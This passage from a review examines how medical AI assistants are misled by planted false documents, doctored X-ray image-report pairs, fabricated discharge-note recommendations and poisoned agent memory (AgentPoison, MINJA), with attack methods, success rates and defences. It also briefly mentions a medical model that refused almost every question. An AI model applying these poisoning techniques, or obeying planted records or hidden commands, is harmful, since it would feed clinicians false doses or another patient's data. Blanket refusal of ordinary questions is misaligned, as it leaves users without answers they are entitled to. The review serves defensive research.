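Amirshahi and colleagues conclude that consistent questions always produce the best results and inconsistent ones the worst, but their tables contain exceptions. When GPT-5 received a helpful document on COVID-19, it was right 86.0% of the time with the consistent wording and 95.8% with the inconsistent wording. The templates also change the source of the claim along with the user's belief. Users who accept the claim always heard it from a doctor, while those who doubt it heard it from a vague source, so the model may have been deferring to the doctor as much as to the user.

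### A true document beside the false one

A working system usually fetches several passages, and some of them are likely to be true. Amirshahi and colleagues tested mixtures of true and false passages only on GPT-4.1. The table shows their results for general questions with the consistent wording, where the false documents were written from scratch.

| What GPT-4.1 received | Correct answers |
|---|---|
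| No document | 92.5% |
| One false document | 1.7% |
| One true document, then one false | 39.1% |
| One false document, then one true | 45.0% |
| Eight false passages, then two true | 4.35% |
| Eight true passages, then two false | 100% |

Adding one true document raised GPT-4.1's rate of correct answers from 1.7% to about 40%. The model still got most of the questions wrong, even though it could answer most of them correctly unaided. The abstract's claim that helpful evidence can preserve robustness therefore holds only when there is enough of that evidence or when the false text is weaker.

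Adding a true document alongside the false one probably helps in two ways. With only one document in the prompt, the model has only one answer to copy. With two that contradict each other, it has to choose, and its training can influence the choice. *HealthContradict* (Zhang, Bornet and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which models relied more on what they had learned in training when the texts in the prompt contradicted each other. The true document also supplies facts the model may lack.

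Zhang and colleagues' own results support the second explanation. They paired 920 correct web pages with 920 incorrect ones on 81 health questions, most of which also come from TREC collections. GPT-4o was right 77.5% of the time with no page, 64.5% with only the incorrect page and 94.5% with the correct page followed by the incorrect one. If the two pages had cancelled each other out, the last figure would have stayed near 77.5%. The prompts told the models to base their answers on the text provided, so some of the errors with incorrect pages occurred because the models followed that instruction.

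The last two rows of the table suggest that the balance of the evidence matters too. However, whichever side had eight passages also came first, so the test can't separate the effect of the number of passages from that of their position. The question pools were also small. The reported percentages are close to multiples of 1/23 for the general questions and 1/16 for the COVID-19 ones, which suggests that several questions dropped out and that a single answer could move a result by four to six points.

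In another test, true and false texts competed for places in the prompt. The collection contained six machine-written false documents for every helpful one, or about 51 per general question. Amirshahi and colleagues cut every document into overlapping passages of 512 words, ranked them with a reranker called MonoT5 and gave GPT-4.1 the top ten. On average, more than nine of these came from the false documents, and GPT-4.1 answered only 13.0% of the neutral general questions correctly. They take this as evidence that retrieval is the main weak point, but false passages would have filled most places even in a random draw. An attacker who plants one or five passages per question would face more competition.

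### Whether the order of documents matters

Amirshahi and colleagues report that the order of the documents had minimal effect, because the confidence intervals for the two orders mostly overlap. In their three examples, however, accuracy was six to eight percentage points higher when the true document came second.

*When Evidence Conflicts* (Han, Lan and Kilicoglu, 2026) found a clearer effect in the opposite direction. It tested six open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters on the HealthContradict pages. Average accuracy was 82.4% with no page, 91.6% with the correct page and 42.5% with the incorrect one. With both pages, it was 82.5% when the correct page came first and 71.4% when it came second. All six models did better with the correct page first, and reversing the order changed between 11.4% and 25.2% of their answers. GPT-4o also did better with the correct page first in Zhang and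 colleagues' test, scoring 94.5%, compared with 81.1% when the incorrect page came first.

The way the models had to answer may explain the difference. Han and colleagues compared the probabilities that a model gave to "yes" and "no" as its next word, while Amirshahi and colleagues let GPT-4.1 write a full response, which lets a model weigh both documents. But no study has compared the two formats on the same documents. Amirshahi's master's thesis, *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Adversarial and Conflicting Evidence* (2026), presents the health experiment again and adds a study in which five models judged claims about COVID-19 and news rumours. In that study, document order did affect the answers. A system designer therefore can't rely on putting the true document in any one position to protect against the false one.

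Han and colleagues also tested whether a model's confidence reveals that it has been misled. When the model was given only the incorrect page, its confidence was not a useful signal. Right answers were no more likely than wrong ones to have high confidence, and discarding the least confident answers made the rest slightly less accurate on average. A separate detector, trained to recognise confident errors, worked better, but it had learned from examples with the same arrangement of pages. In a real system, nobody knows in advance which pages are wrong.

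### What the figures leave out

The 4.4% figure applies when a false document is the only evidence given to the generator. This could happen if an attacker fills all the search results, or if a system passes on only one passage. An assistant that fetches 16 or 32 passages will usually find something true on a well-covered subject. Multiplying the 4.4% by Xian and colleagues' retrieval rates wouldn't give a valid estimate of overall risk, because their passages mostly contained unrelated text.

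All 49 questions are about whether something works. A question about the dose of brelonaxine has many possible wrong answers, some harmless and some dangerous, and a stance classifier would not distinguish between them. An answer could also have the correct stance and still repeat a false detail from the document. Amirshahi and colleagues acknowledge that their measure does not account for completeness or clarity.

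The small number of questions also limits precision. The 4.4% is based on 229 answers, and the published interval of 1.7% to 7.0% is about what one would expect if each answer were to a separate, independent question. But the answers cover only 27 questions, and documents on the same question are likely to succeed or fail together, so the true uncertainty is greater. It is still much too small to explain a fall from 88.9% to 4.4%.

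### Tests on newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment on models released in 2026. The closest test is *MedMisBench* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026), which covers 11 model configurations, including versions of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The researchers added one false sentence supporting a wrong option to each of 10,932 multiple-choice medical questions. Average accuracy fell from 71.1% to 38.0%. Of the answers that had been right, 51.5% became wrong, and most of these switched to the option the sentence supported.

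More capable models were not always more resistant. Gemini 3.1 Pro, set to reason at length, had the highest accuracy on the original questions (83.5%), but 65.0% of its right answers became wrong. GPT-5.4 with medium reasoning began at 81.3%, and 36.1% of its right answers became wrong. The apparent source also mattered. Sentences attributed to an authority, such as a guideline or a discharge note, overturned 69.5% of right answers.

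In a second MedMisBench condition, the prompt contained one true sentence for the right option and a false sentence for each wrong one. Average accuracy returned to 70.5%, although the false sentences usually outnumbered the true one. In Amirshahi and colleagues' pools, by contrast, eight false passages outweighed two true ones. The results probably differ because each false sentence in MedMisBench supported a different answer, while the false passages in the pools all agreed, as they would if an attacker had planted them.

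Although average accuracy recovered in the mixed condition, 18.7% of the originally right answers still became wrong. Other answers improved because the true sentence revealed the solution. The stronger commercial models lost fewer than 10% of their right answers, but some open models lost up to 52%.

These results show that models from 2026 can still be misled, but they are not a direct replication. The questions are mostly examination items, and the false text is a single sentence in the prompt, not a retrieved document. A panel of clinicians and clinical researchers also found that the official answer was clearly still correct after the sentence was added in only 84.3% of the items they reviewed, so some of the changed answers may have been reasonable.

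Telling models to be sceptical seems to offer little protection. In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) replaced the treatment in reports of real clinical trials with a nonsense word, an unrelated drug, an everyday object or a poison, then gave the reports to nine models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models mostly drew the same conclusions as from the genuine reports. When the substituted treatment was a SIM card, one model suggested that the term might mean a flat, absorbable material. Without the reports, the models more often answered that the effect was uncertain.

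A prompt that encouraged scepticism made "uncertain" answers more common, but it barely helped the models tell absurd trials from genuine ones. For every model, "uncertain" answers were on average less than 13 percentage points more common for the altered reports than for the originals. Following the text was partly reasonable, since the questions asked what the supplied studies showed. Mo and colleagues accept that models should usually follow the evidence they receive, but they don't settle when a model should stop doing so.

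## Planted images and reports, and whether medically trained models resist them

Some radiology assistants search past scans as well as text, and use similar images and their reports to help read a new scan. An attacker can therefore plant a false report alongside a convincing image. Two studies tested this attack on chest X-rays, and one also used tissue slides. It remains unclear whether medical training makes a model harder to mislead.

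### How an assistant searches past scans

The corpus of such an assistant pairs each image with a text, usually a radiologist's report. The search works much as it does for text, except that an encoder embeds the images and the system compares the new scan with the stored ones. It usually scores them by cosine similarity, the inner product of two embeddings divided by the product of their lengths. The generator is a vision-language model, a language model that also accepts images.

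Retrieval can help a model write much more accurate reports on medical scans. In *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o write reports on scans from IU X-Ray, a public set of chest X-rays. Retrieval raised the share of its reports that were factually consistent with the radiologist's report from 8% to 74%.

A system that compares only images never checks whether a report fits the question. The planted passages in Xian and colleagues' test repeated the user's words, but false text in an image-only system doesn't need to, because the system retrieves it by its image.

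### MedThreatRAG and the partly open corpus

Zuo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How to make Medical AI Systems safer?*, assume a corpus that is regularly updated with contributions from users or automated pipelines. The attacker can't edit the corpus directly but can submit image-report pairs. The researchers simulated this setup and did not study an existing hospital system.

Zuo and colleagues' framework, MedThreatRAG, includes three attacks. The text attack pairs an image with a plausible but wrong report. The image attack uses an image generator to make synthetic chest X-rays that match many clinical questions at once. The combined attack joins an image and a text that contradict each other medically but that the retriever treats as a good match. Zuo and colleagues say that the attacker needs no access to the models' parameters, but their formulas for the combined attack adjust the image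 and the text by following gradients, which requires that access or at least a close copy of the models.

The researchers planted pairs at rates of 15% and 35%. They retrieved with CLIP and OpenCLIP, two general-purpose image and text encoders, and added a reranker. The generators were LLaVA-Med-1.5, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on biomedical images and text, and the general model Qwen-VL. Both answered questions about scans from IU X-Ray and MIMIC-CXR, a large collection of hospital X-rays. The table shows their accuracy.

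| Condition | LLaVA-Med, IU X-Ray | Qwen-VL, IU X-Ray | LLaVA-Med, MIMIC-CXR | Qwen-VL, MIMIC-CXR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 75.5% | 71.7% | 75.8% | 72.0% |
| Clean retrieval | 86.7% | 82.9% | 89.8% | 86.0% |
| Image attack, 35% | 79.0% | 74.2% | 82.1% | 77.0% |
| Text attack, 35% | 74.6% | 70.2% | 76.3% | 72.8% |
| Combined attack, 15% | 77.2% | 75.8% | 80.8% | 78.6% |
| Combined attack, 35% | 71.2% | 66.3% | 73.8% | 68.7% |

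At a poisoning rate of 35%, the combined attack made both models less accurate than they were without retrieval, but at 15% retrieval still helped a little. An attacker would struggle to supply a third of a hospital's archive. Zuo and colleagues conclude that a single planted pair can steer answers, but these tests don't show that. They also report that the generator is the most vulnerable component, which is hard to assess because poisoning any one component at 15% lowered accuracy more than the combined attack did at the same rate.

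### M3Att and the unknown question

M3Att, the attack Yang and colleagues propose, needs far fewer planted pairs and no knowledge of the user's scan or question. The attacker can add pairs to the corpus and has a sample of similar images, but can't see the generator's parameters or the retrieved pairs.

Chest X-rays look much alike, so their embeddings lie close together. Many genuine images therefore compete for any new scan, and a few ordinary planted images would rarely rank first. But the embeddings also form clusters, which give the attacker something to aim at. M3Att sorts the sample into 40 clusters and computes an average embedding μ for typical images in each. It then alters one image per cluster so as to

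maximise cos(f(x), μ), subject to |xⱼ − x⁰ⱼ| ≤ 16/255 for every pixel j

Here x⁰ is the original image, x is the altered one and f is the encoder. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, no pixel changes by more than about 0.06. The altered image resembles a typical member of its cluster, so the retriever fetches it for many new scans. In one example, the share of test scans with a planted image in the top five results rose from 0.01% to 5%.

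An attacker who has the encoder's parameters can compute these changes directly. An attacker without them can estimate the changes by trying small random ones, which worked about as well. The second method still requires the embedding of each trial image, which fits poorly with the assumption that the attacker can't see the retriever's output. This may matter little in practice, because the three encoders in the study (CLIP, BGE-VL and SigLIP) are public.

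The 40 planted pairs made up less than 1% of each corpus. With CLIP on IU X-Ray, Yang and colleagues measured a retrieval success rate of 33% when the system fetched one pair, 61% when it fetched three and 76% when it fetched five.

### False reports that a clinician might accept

Yang and colleagues argue that a model with medical knowledge will correct or reject a blunt factual error. They therefore had GPT-5 alter real reports while keeping them clinically plausible. GPT-5 made findings sound more or less severe, replaced the diagnosis with one that looks similar on a scan and is about as likely, or changed the urgency of the recommendation.

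Suppose that brelonaxine, the invented hives drug, has inflamed a patient's lungs, and the assistant retrieves a planted image and report. The image shows shadows like those in the patient's lungs. If the false report describes the image as normal, the model may detect the conflict. The falsehood is harder to detect if the report describes the shadows correctly but attributes them to a mild infection, and the assistant may then not suggest stopping the drug.

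The argument is plausible, but the experiments don't test it directly because none of the comparison attacks used a plainly wrong diagnosis. Yang and colleagues compared M3Att with versions that lacked either the altered images or the false text, and with LIAR, an attack they adapted from outside medicine. When the system had fetched a planted pair, average scores were three to four points lower with M3Att than with LIAR. LIAR's weaker effect on the answer is unsurprising, since its text was a string of words optimised for retrieval.

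Tests on text suggest that blunt falsehoods can mislead models effectively. In a test by Amirshahi and colleagues, GPT-4.1 nearly always adopted the false answer when a document openly argued for it. *Measuring Epistemic Resilience of LLMs Under Misleading Medical Context* (2026) reports that the most damaging false statements in the MedMisBench tests were formal and worded like rules. Covert wording may matter more for images, where the model can compare the report with the scan.

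### Defenses in the two studies

Zuo and colleagues recommend several safeguards but tested none. They suggest checking new reports against medical databases, screening images for signs of artificial generation, and rejecting pairs whose image and text do not match. They also suggest keeping signed records of where each entry came from and letting clinicians override the retriever.

Yang and colleagues tested seven filters on IU X-Ray with CLIP. Some filters acted before or during the search, removing suspicious clusters of images or texts, mismatched image-text pairs, or unnatural language. Others removed outliers among the search results, or results with unusually high or low similarity scores. With one pair retrieved, discarding results with very high scores worked best, but it lowered the attack's retrieval success rate only from 33% to 25%. With five pairs, checking whether the image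 and text matched worked best, lowering the rate from 76% to 58%. Nobody has tested the filters in combination.

The researchers also asked two doctoral students in medicine to find the planted texts in a pool of 200. The students' average F1 score, which combines the share of flagged texts that were planted with the share of planted texts found, was 0.09 with two planted texts and 0.49 with 20. The lower score is partly due to how few texts were planted. A student who found one of the two but wrongly flagged 20 others would score 0.09. The exercise didn't test whether radiologists would notice the altered images.

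### LLaVA-Med compared with general models

Medical training could make a model more or less resistant to planted falsehoods. It should help the model detect when a report conflicts with the scan or with established facts. But fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on specialised material, uses clinical text that is mostly accurate, so the model may learn to treat anything written in that style as accurate.

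Zuo and colleagues favour the first view and attribute Qwen-VL's lower scores to its limited medical knowledge, but their results are less clear. Under the combined attack at 35%, Qwen-VL lost 17 percentage points of accuracy on each dataset and LLaVA-Med lost 15 to 16. On IU X-Ray, LLaVA-Med's F1 score fell from 79.0 to 51.4, while Qwen-VL's fell from 72.5 to 57.4. This contradicts the paper's statement that Qwen-VL always did worst.

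Yang and colleagues compared LLaVA-Med with four general models. The models answered questions and wrote reports about chest X-rays from IU X-Ray and MIMIC-CXR, and classified tissue images from three other datasets. The system fetched one pair per scan. For questions and classification, the researchers rescaled accuracy so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect result scores 100:

score = 100 × max(0, (s − r)/(1 − r))

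where s is the accuracy and r is the accuracy expected from guessing. Three language models judged the reports, and their scores correlated well (0.85) with those of two medically trained volunteers on a sample of 100.

The table averages the eleven scores for each generator. The clean and attacked columns cover CLIP and BGE-VL, and the last column covers only cases where the system fetched a planted pair.

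| Generator | No retrieval | Clean retrieval | Under M3Att | Planted pair fetched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 31.4 | 65.3 | 54.3 | 31.1 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 52.6 | 71.8 | 62.8 | 42.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 37.7 | 57.0 | 50.1 | 31.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28.7 | 57.4 | 47.2 | 22.5 |
| LLaVA-Med | 16.3 | 39.4 | 30.8 | 14.7 |

LLaVA-Med lost 8.6 points under attack, in the middle of the range, but this was 22% of its low starting score, compared with 12% to 18% for the general models. Yang and colleagues report an average loss of 8.78% across all models, which appears to mean percentage points. All five models still did better under attack than without retrieval, because retrieval did not return a planted pair for most scans. When it did, the benefit of retrieval disappeared, although those cases may also have been harder than average.

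Results differ by task. With clean retrieval, 78% of LLaVA-Med's reports on IU X-Ray were factually consistent, but only 3% were when the system retrieved a planted pair. GPT-5's share fell from 85% to 69%. On slides of colorectal tissue, however, LLaVA-Med resisted best. It scored 24 with a planted pair, about the same as without retrieval. GPT-4o and GPT-5 scored about 46 and 45 without retrieval, and both fell to 0 with a planted pair.

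These differences can't be attributed to medical training alone, because LLaVA-Med dates from 2023 and the general models are newer and stronger on most of these tasks. A fair test would compare LLaVA-Med with the general model its developers built it from, and neither study did this.

### Medical language models given misleading text

Zhang and colleagues came closer to a fair test with their HealthContradict web pages. They compared general models with versions that other developers had fine-tuned on medical material, including two Meditron models. The table shows the share of correct answers.

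| Model | No page | Correct page | Incorrect page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 77.9% | 70.0% | 37.8% |
| Meditron3-8B, its medical version | 82.4% | 91.1% | 60.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.3% | 76.7% | 54.7% |
| Meditron3-Qwen2.5-7B, its medical version | 83.8% | 87.6% | 41.5% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that medical models are better at using correct text and at resisting incorrect text. The results for both model pairs support the first claim, but only those for the Llama pair support the second. An incorrect page overturned 32% of the answers that Meditron3-8B had got right unaided, compared with 59% for Llama. However, Llama also did worse with a correct page than with none, so Meditron3-8B may be better at reading long web pages rather than more sceptical of them.

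The medical version of Qwen followed the page more closely whether the page was right or wrong, which is what one would expect if fine-tuning makes a model rely more on the page. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the two medical models differ because only Meditron3-8B had been trained to follow instructions. They also tested a pair with 1 billion parameters, but the general model in that pair answered "yes" to almost everything, so the comparison is little evidence about resistance.

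Medical knowledge may help little when the added text contains no error. Manczak, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Shallow Robustness, Deep Vulnerabilities*, had models answer 1,273 examination questions and then showed them a text presented as retrieved information. GPT-4.1 had written each text to support a wrong option while remaining medically accurate and not contradicting the right answer. The accuracy of the larger version of MedGemma, Google's open medical model, fell from 84.7% to 27.6%. GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 92.5% to 47.8%, and Claude Sonnet 4's from 91.2% to 13.5%.

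MedGemma did much better with texts about unusual presentations or the limits of the correct answer. The larger version's accuracy fell by about one percentage point, while GPT-4.1's fell by 20. But when the prompt included a claim that a senior clinician preferred a wrong option, the smaller version's accuracy fell from 64.2% to 32.9%, while GPT-4.1's barely changed. Manczak and colleagues call the overall results mixed. They did not test Gemma, the general model behind MedGemma, so their results can't separate the effect of medical training from other differences between the models.

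## False statements in patient records

Some clinical assistants answer questions about one patient, such as which drugs she takes or why a colleague stopped one of them, by searching her record instead of the medical literature. A false passage reaches the answer more easily from a record, which holds few other passages and often none that contradict it. In a test published in February 2026, language models accepted fabricated recommendations in discharge notes 46.1% of the time, even though they were prompted to look for errors. False text can also enter a record by accident, through copying or transcription.

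### Searching one patient's record

An electronic record combines structured fields with free text. The structured fields hold prescriptions, test results and diagnoses as separate database entries, usually with a date and an author. The free text consists of notes, discharge summaries and letters. An assistant can query the structured fields directly. It can also search the free text by selecting only documents with the patient's identifier and then ranking passages by relevance to the question, as in a literature search.

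When the search is limited to one patient's record, a false passage is ranked against far fewer others than in a literature search, which can cover millions. If a patient's notes come to 40 passages and the assistant fetches 16, even a passage picked at random would reach the generator 40% of the time, and one that names the drug in question would almost always reach it. If the whole record fits into the model's input, the assistant may skip the ranking altogether.

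The record may also contain no true passage to retrieve. Many labels and papers state the usual dose of a common drug, but perhaps only one note explains why this patient stopped taking it. If that note is wrong, nothing else in the record corrects it. A mistakenly recorded allergy poses a similar problem, because later notes tend to repeat it and few clinicians would think to write that the patient tolerates the drug.

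Clinicians have good reasons to trust the record. They or their colleagues wrote it, and care would be much slower if every new doctor verified every entry. Designers of hospital assistants also trust the record when they tell the model to answer from it. A model that treated every entry as unreliable would be useless, so designers have to decide which entries it should check and against what.

### How false text gets in

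Clinicians often begin a note by copying the previous one and editing it, so an error that nobody corrects reappears under a new date. Suppose a patient takes 5 mg of brelonaxine, the invented hives drug, and a note from March gives the dose as 50 mg by mistake. Clinicians copy the line in April, May and June. When a doctor asks about the dose, the assistant may retrieve four notes with 50 mg and one prescription for 5 mg. All four notes repeat one mistake, though they look like independent confirmations. The repetition matters because generators may favor the answer that most passages support, as GPT-4.1 appeared to do in Amirshahi and colleagues' test of mixed passages.

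An assistant could merge repeated text and show who first wrote it and when. The date of each note alone is not enough, and it can do harm if the system favours recent notes, because every copy makes the error look newer.

Automatic transcription also adds errors. Patil and colleagues warn that software that drafts notes from recorded consultations may omit relevant negatives, such as the absence of chest pain, or confuse the timing of events. A drug the patient took last year could then appear as current. Digital Health Insights' *AI is susceptible to authoritative-sounding false health claims, just like humans* (2026) describes another possible failure, in which a clinician mentions a health myth to correct it and the software does not record the correction.

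Patil and colleagues recommend that clinicians edit the software's drafts, that hospitals sample finished notes for quality, and that the software keep audit logs. Editing matters most because the same software may later take its own earlier text as input. Epic, the leading vendor of record systems, offers a tool that drafts notes and messages and also extracts medication details from the chart. An unsupported detail in a signed note could therefore reappear months later in a summary of the patient's history.

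Other false text comes from outside the hospital, in patients' lists of their medicines and in letters from other clinics that staff cannot easily verify. A provenance label, which records where a document came from, would let the assistant attribute a dose to the patient's own list instead of stating it as fact. The system has to attach the label to every passage when it splits the document, or the generator will not receive it. But labels can also make a falsehood more persuasive, as Zhou and colleagues found when they attributed false sentences to an authority.

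A staff member or someone with a stolen account may falsify an entry, perhaps to hide a mistake. An audit log shows which account made the change and when. This helps investigators afterwards, but the assistant may use the false entry in the meantime.

### Fabricated recommendations in discharge notes

The largest test of false statements in clinical notes comes from a team led by Mahmud Omar at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai in New York and appeared in *The Lancet Digital Health*. According to *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation*, two physicians took real discharge notes from MIMIC, a research database of hospital records, and inserted one fabricated recommendation into each. Physicians also selected 140 false claims from more than 760 posts on public forums and wrote 300 short cases containing false claims.

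Accounts of the study's size differ. Mount Sinai's press release, *Can Medical AI Lie?*, gives nine models and more than a million prompts, while most other accounts give 20 models and more than 3.4 million prompts. The larger prompt count fits the study's design. HCPLive's *Mapping Medical Misinformation Risks in the Age of Generative AI* reports 158,000 neutral prompts. The team repeated each of these in ten versions that added a logical fallacy, such as an appeal to popularity. According to Science-Based Medicine, the models answered two questions each time, one about false content and one about faulty reasoning. Multiplying 158,000 by eleven versions and two questions gives about 3.5 million.

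The neutral prompt asked the model to review a recommendation and say whether anything in it was medically incorrect. HCPLive reports that the models accepted the false claim 31.7% of the time across all the material. The rate was 46.1% for discharge notes and 8.9% for forum posts, and it was also low for cases written by physicians. One altered discharge note advised patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to drink cold milk, and several models accepted this as ordinary guidance.

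Eyal Klang, one of the study's senior authors, concluded in Mount Sinai's press release that the wording of a claim influences these models more than its accuracy does. The study does not establish this, because the claims differed as well as the format. The forum posts contained popular myths, which the models had probably seen debunked in training, while physicians invented the recommendations for the notes. The low rate for the physicians' own cases also suggests that clinical language alone doesn't explain the result. To isolate the effect of style, researchers would have to place the same claims in both a discharge note and a forum post.

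The added fallacies had mixed effects. Telling the models that many people supported a claim cut acceptance to 11.9%, perhaps because such wording is typical of misinformation. According to Science-Based Medicine, an endorsement by a senior clinician raised acceptance slightly, from 32% to 35%.

The 46.1% is not an estimate of how often a false statement would end up in a summary. The prompt helped the models by asking them to find errors, which a doctor who wants a summary would not normally do. But a summary may omit the false recommendation, and a model that can write freely may express doubt, whereas the test allowed only acceptance or rejection. The physicians put a falsehood into every note they altered, so the study does not measure how common false statements are in real records.

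Medical training did not stop models from accepting false claims. According to Digital Health Insights, models built for medicine accepted between 30% and 55% of them, compared with 10.6% for the general model GPT-4o. A *Lancet* commentary in the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *Large language models and misinformation* states that medical models did consistently worse than general ones. This can't be true of every pair, because Gemma-3-4B-it, a small general model, accepted 63.6%, more than any of the medical models.

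Model size may explain part of the gap. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters accepted more than 45% of the claims on average, while those with more than 30 billion mostly stayed below 25%. Many medical models are small, so these figures can't isolate the effect of medical training. A low acceptance rate can also be misleading. Dennstädt points out in *Medical False Statements* that MediPhi, a medical model, accepted no false claims, but only because it refused to answer almost every question. The models named in these accounts date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

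### Invented tests and signs

In an earlier study, *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, the same group (Omar, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) gave six models 300 simulated cases, each with one invented laboratory test, clinical sign or disease. One of the invented tests was "serum neurostatin", according to HealthDay's *AI Chatbots Easily Misled by Fake Medical Info*. The researchers counted an error whenever a model elaborated on the invented detail.

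On average, the models repeated or elaborated on the planted falsehood in 66% of cases. A prompt designed to reduce these errors lowered the average to 44%, and the rate for GPT-4o, the best model, fell from 53% to 23%. Setting the temperature to zero, which makes a model choose the most likely next word every time, did not significantly reduce errors. Short versions of a case produced slightly more errors than long ones with the same medical content.

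The warning helped in Omar and colleagues' study, whereas Mo and colleagues found that a sceptical prompt barely helped models tell absurd trial reports from genuine ones, but the two studies used different measures. Omar and colleagues counted only errors on cases with an invented detail, so a prompt that made a model more cautious about everything would also have improved its score. Their abstract gives no corresponding rate for cases in which every detail was real.

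*Clinical Plausibility in Large Language Model Robustness Testing for Medicine* (2026), a review of such tests, classes the study as unlike real-world use because the researchers misrepresented facts on purpose. They did write the cases that way, but transcription software could give the model the same kind of text by turning the name of a real test into one that doesn't exist.

A more serious limitation is that medical knowledge is enough to expose most of these falsehoods. Cold milk is the wrong advice for anyone with a bleeding oesophagus, and no laboratory measures serum neurostatin. Medical knowledge can't expose many of the errors that occur in patient records. A statement that a patient has taken brelonaxine since March is medically plausible, and it may be false only for her. To detect the error, the assistant has to compare the statement with another source.

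### Checking notes against orders

The most convenient source to check the notes against is often the structured part of the same record. In the example of the copied dose, software could extract "brelonaxine 50 mg" from the notes, look up the active prescription and show the doctor both values with their dates and authors. The software doesn't have to judge which dose is medically plausible, so it can catch an error that a language model would miss.

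When a note and a prescription conflict, the software should not automatically use the prescription. Patients stop taking drugs without telling anyone, and a drug prescribed at another clinic may not appear in the hospital's orders. Comparing the two records also fails to catch the error if a clinician wrote the prescription from the false note, because the records then match. Time stamps may reveal this if the note is older than the order, but they can't show which dose is right.

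Someone therefore has to ask the patient, the pharmacy or the original prescriber. Patil and colleagues classify software that helps reconcile medication lists as intermediate risk. They call for local validation, clear attribution of sources, and rules for passing uncertain results to a person. Clinicians who receive too many requests for confirmation may start to approve them unread, so it would make sense to require confirmation only for discrepancies that could change treatment, such as a tenfold difference in dose, and merely display the rest.

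None of the studies described here tested such a comparison on records with planted errors. In a fairly simple experiment, researchers could alter doses in some notes, leave the orders intact, and count how often doctors act on the false dose with and without the comparison.

### Attacks on agents that query records

Some assistants write and run code to answer questions from a database of patient records. EHRAgent, a research system of this kind, stores past questions with its reasoning and code, and retrieves the most similar ones as examples for each new question. An attacker who plants a false example in this memory can change answers about a patient whose record is correct.

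*AgentPoison* (2024) tested EHRAgent with false examples in its memory. EHRAgent normally starts with four examples, and nearly all the attacks compared worked well against a memory that small, so the researchers added 700 entries from successful runs to make the test harder. Few outsiders could carry out the attack, because it requires direct write access to the memory and the false examples take effect when a question contains a particular trigger phrase.

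*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes MINJA, an attack without these requirements. The attacker is an ordinary user who can only ask questions, but all users share one memory. Some of the attacker's questions include a false claim that links one patient to another patient's data. The agent follows the claim and stores its own mistaken reasoning as an example for later users. EHRAgent stores every completed question because its users can't easily judge whether its code was right, so no one confirms an example before the agent reuses it.

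The researchers tested nine pairs of patients with 30 questions per pair. In 57.0% of the answers, the agent's reasoning led to the other patient's data. In a second database, they replaced one drug with another in 90.0% of attempts. Performance on unrelated questions changed by less than one percentage point on average, so staff who used the agent for other patients would probably not notice anything wrong.

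These rates depend on how many genuine entries the memory holds. Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, repeated the attack on a patient-record agent with an empty memory and with six genuine entries, two of them about the targeted patient. The table shows the share of test questions on which the attack succeeded.

| Test | Model | Less genuine material | More genuine material |
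|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues, wrong patient | GPT-4 | 68.9% (25 questions) | 31.1% (100 questions) |
| Dong and colleagues, wrong drug | GPT-4 | 95.6% (25 questions) | 88.9% (100 questions) |
| Sunil and colleagues, wrong patient | GPT-4o-mini | 62% (no entries) | 6.67% (six entries) |
| Sunil and colleagues, wrong patient | Llama-3.1-8B | 52.94% (no entries) | 0% (six entries) |

Dong and colleagues suggest that questions about different patients are short and look alike, so genuine examples crowd out the false ones. The attack's success lasted longer with drug questions. The steep fall in Sunil and colleagues' test supports the idea that an almost empty memory is unusually vulnerable, but it is weak evidence that a busy hospital system would be safe. The test used one pair of patients and only two attack questions per trial, and its agent compared questions letter by letter instead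 of by embedding. The sample may also have been very small, since one success in 15 trials would give the 6.67% success rate.

Giving each user a separate memory would keep one person's false examples from reaching others. Dong and colleagues object that an attacker could take over another user's account, which is possible but considerably harder than asking questions. Sunil and colleagues instead gave each entry a trust score and filtered out low-scoring ones. They found the threshold difficult to set, because a strict one could block every entry and a lenient one missed subtle attacks.

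A much simpler check might work for the patient swap. Before running the code, the software could compare the patient number in the user's question with the number in the code and stop if they differ. Sometimes the difference would be legitimate, such as after a hospital merges duplicate records, and a clinician could then confirm it. Dong and colleagues did not test this check.

### False facts and hidden instructions

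A document in a patient's record can mislead a model through a hidden instruction or a false fact. A hidden instruction is text addressed to the model, such as a command to recommend a certain drug whatever the user asks. Such commands succeeded in 102 of 108 simulated consultations in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*. A false fact contains no command. For example, the false line "brelonaxine 50 mg once daily" differs from a correct entry by only one digit.

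Defenses against hidden instructions look for text written to direct the model, or train the model to treat retrieved text as information, never as orders. Neither approach applies to a false dose. A model that ignored every command in the record would still use the dose, because the search is meant to supply such information.

MINJA falls between the two because its questions combine a false claim about where data are stored with directions to act on it. Dong and colleagues asked GPT-4o to flag questions that might be at all risky. It caught 123 of 135 attack questions in the patient test but also flagged 34 of 50 genuine ones, which would make the agent nearly unusable. A prompt describing this attack caught 131, but it caught none of the 135 attack questions aimed at a shopping agent. *MAFIA* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) worded the false claims as plain facts, and a similar language-model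 filter caught at most 7.4% of them, compared with up to 83.3% for MINJA.

The distinction between false statements and hidden commands matters less once an agent can act on its own. A false allergy could lead it to cancel a prescription, as could a hidden command. Patil and colleagues recommend explicit limits on what an agent may do, human approval at defined steps, and a way to reverse important actions. These measures reduce the damage from either kind of text even if every filter misses it, provided that the person approving an action checks the underlying fact against a source other than the agent's summary.

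## Fabricated abstracts that change drug predictions

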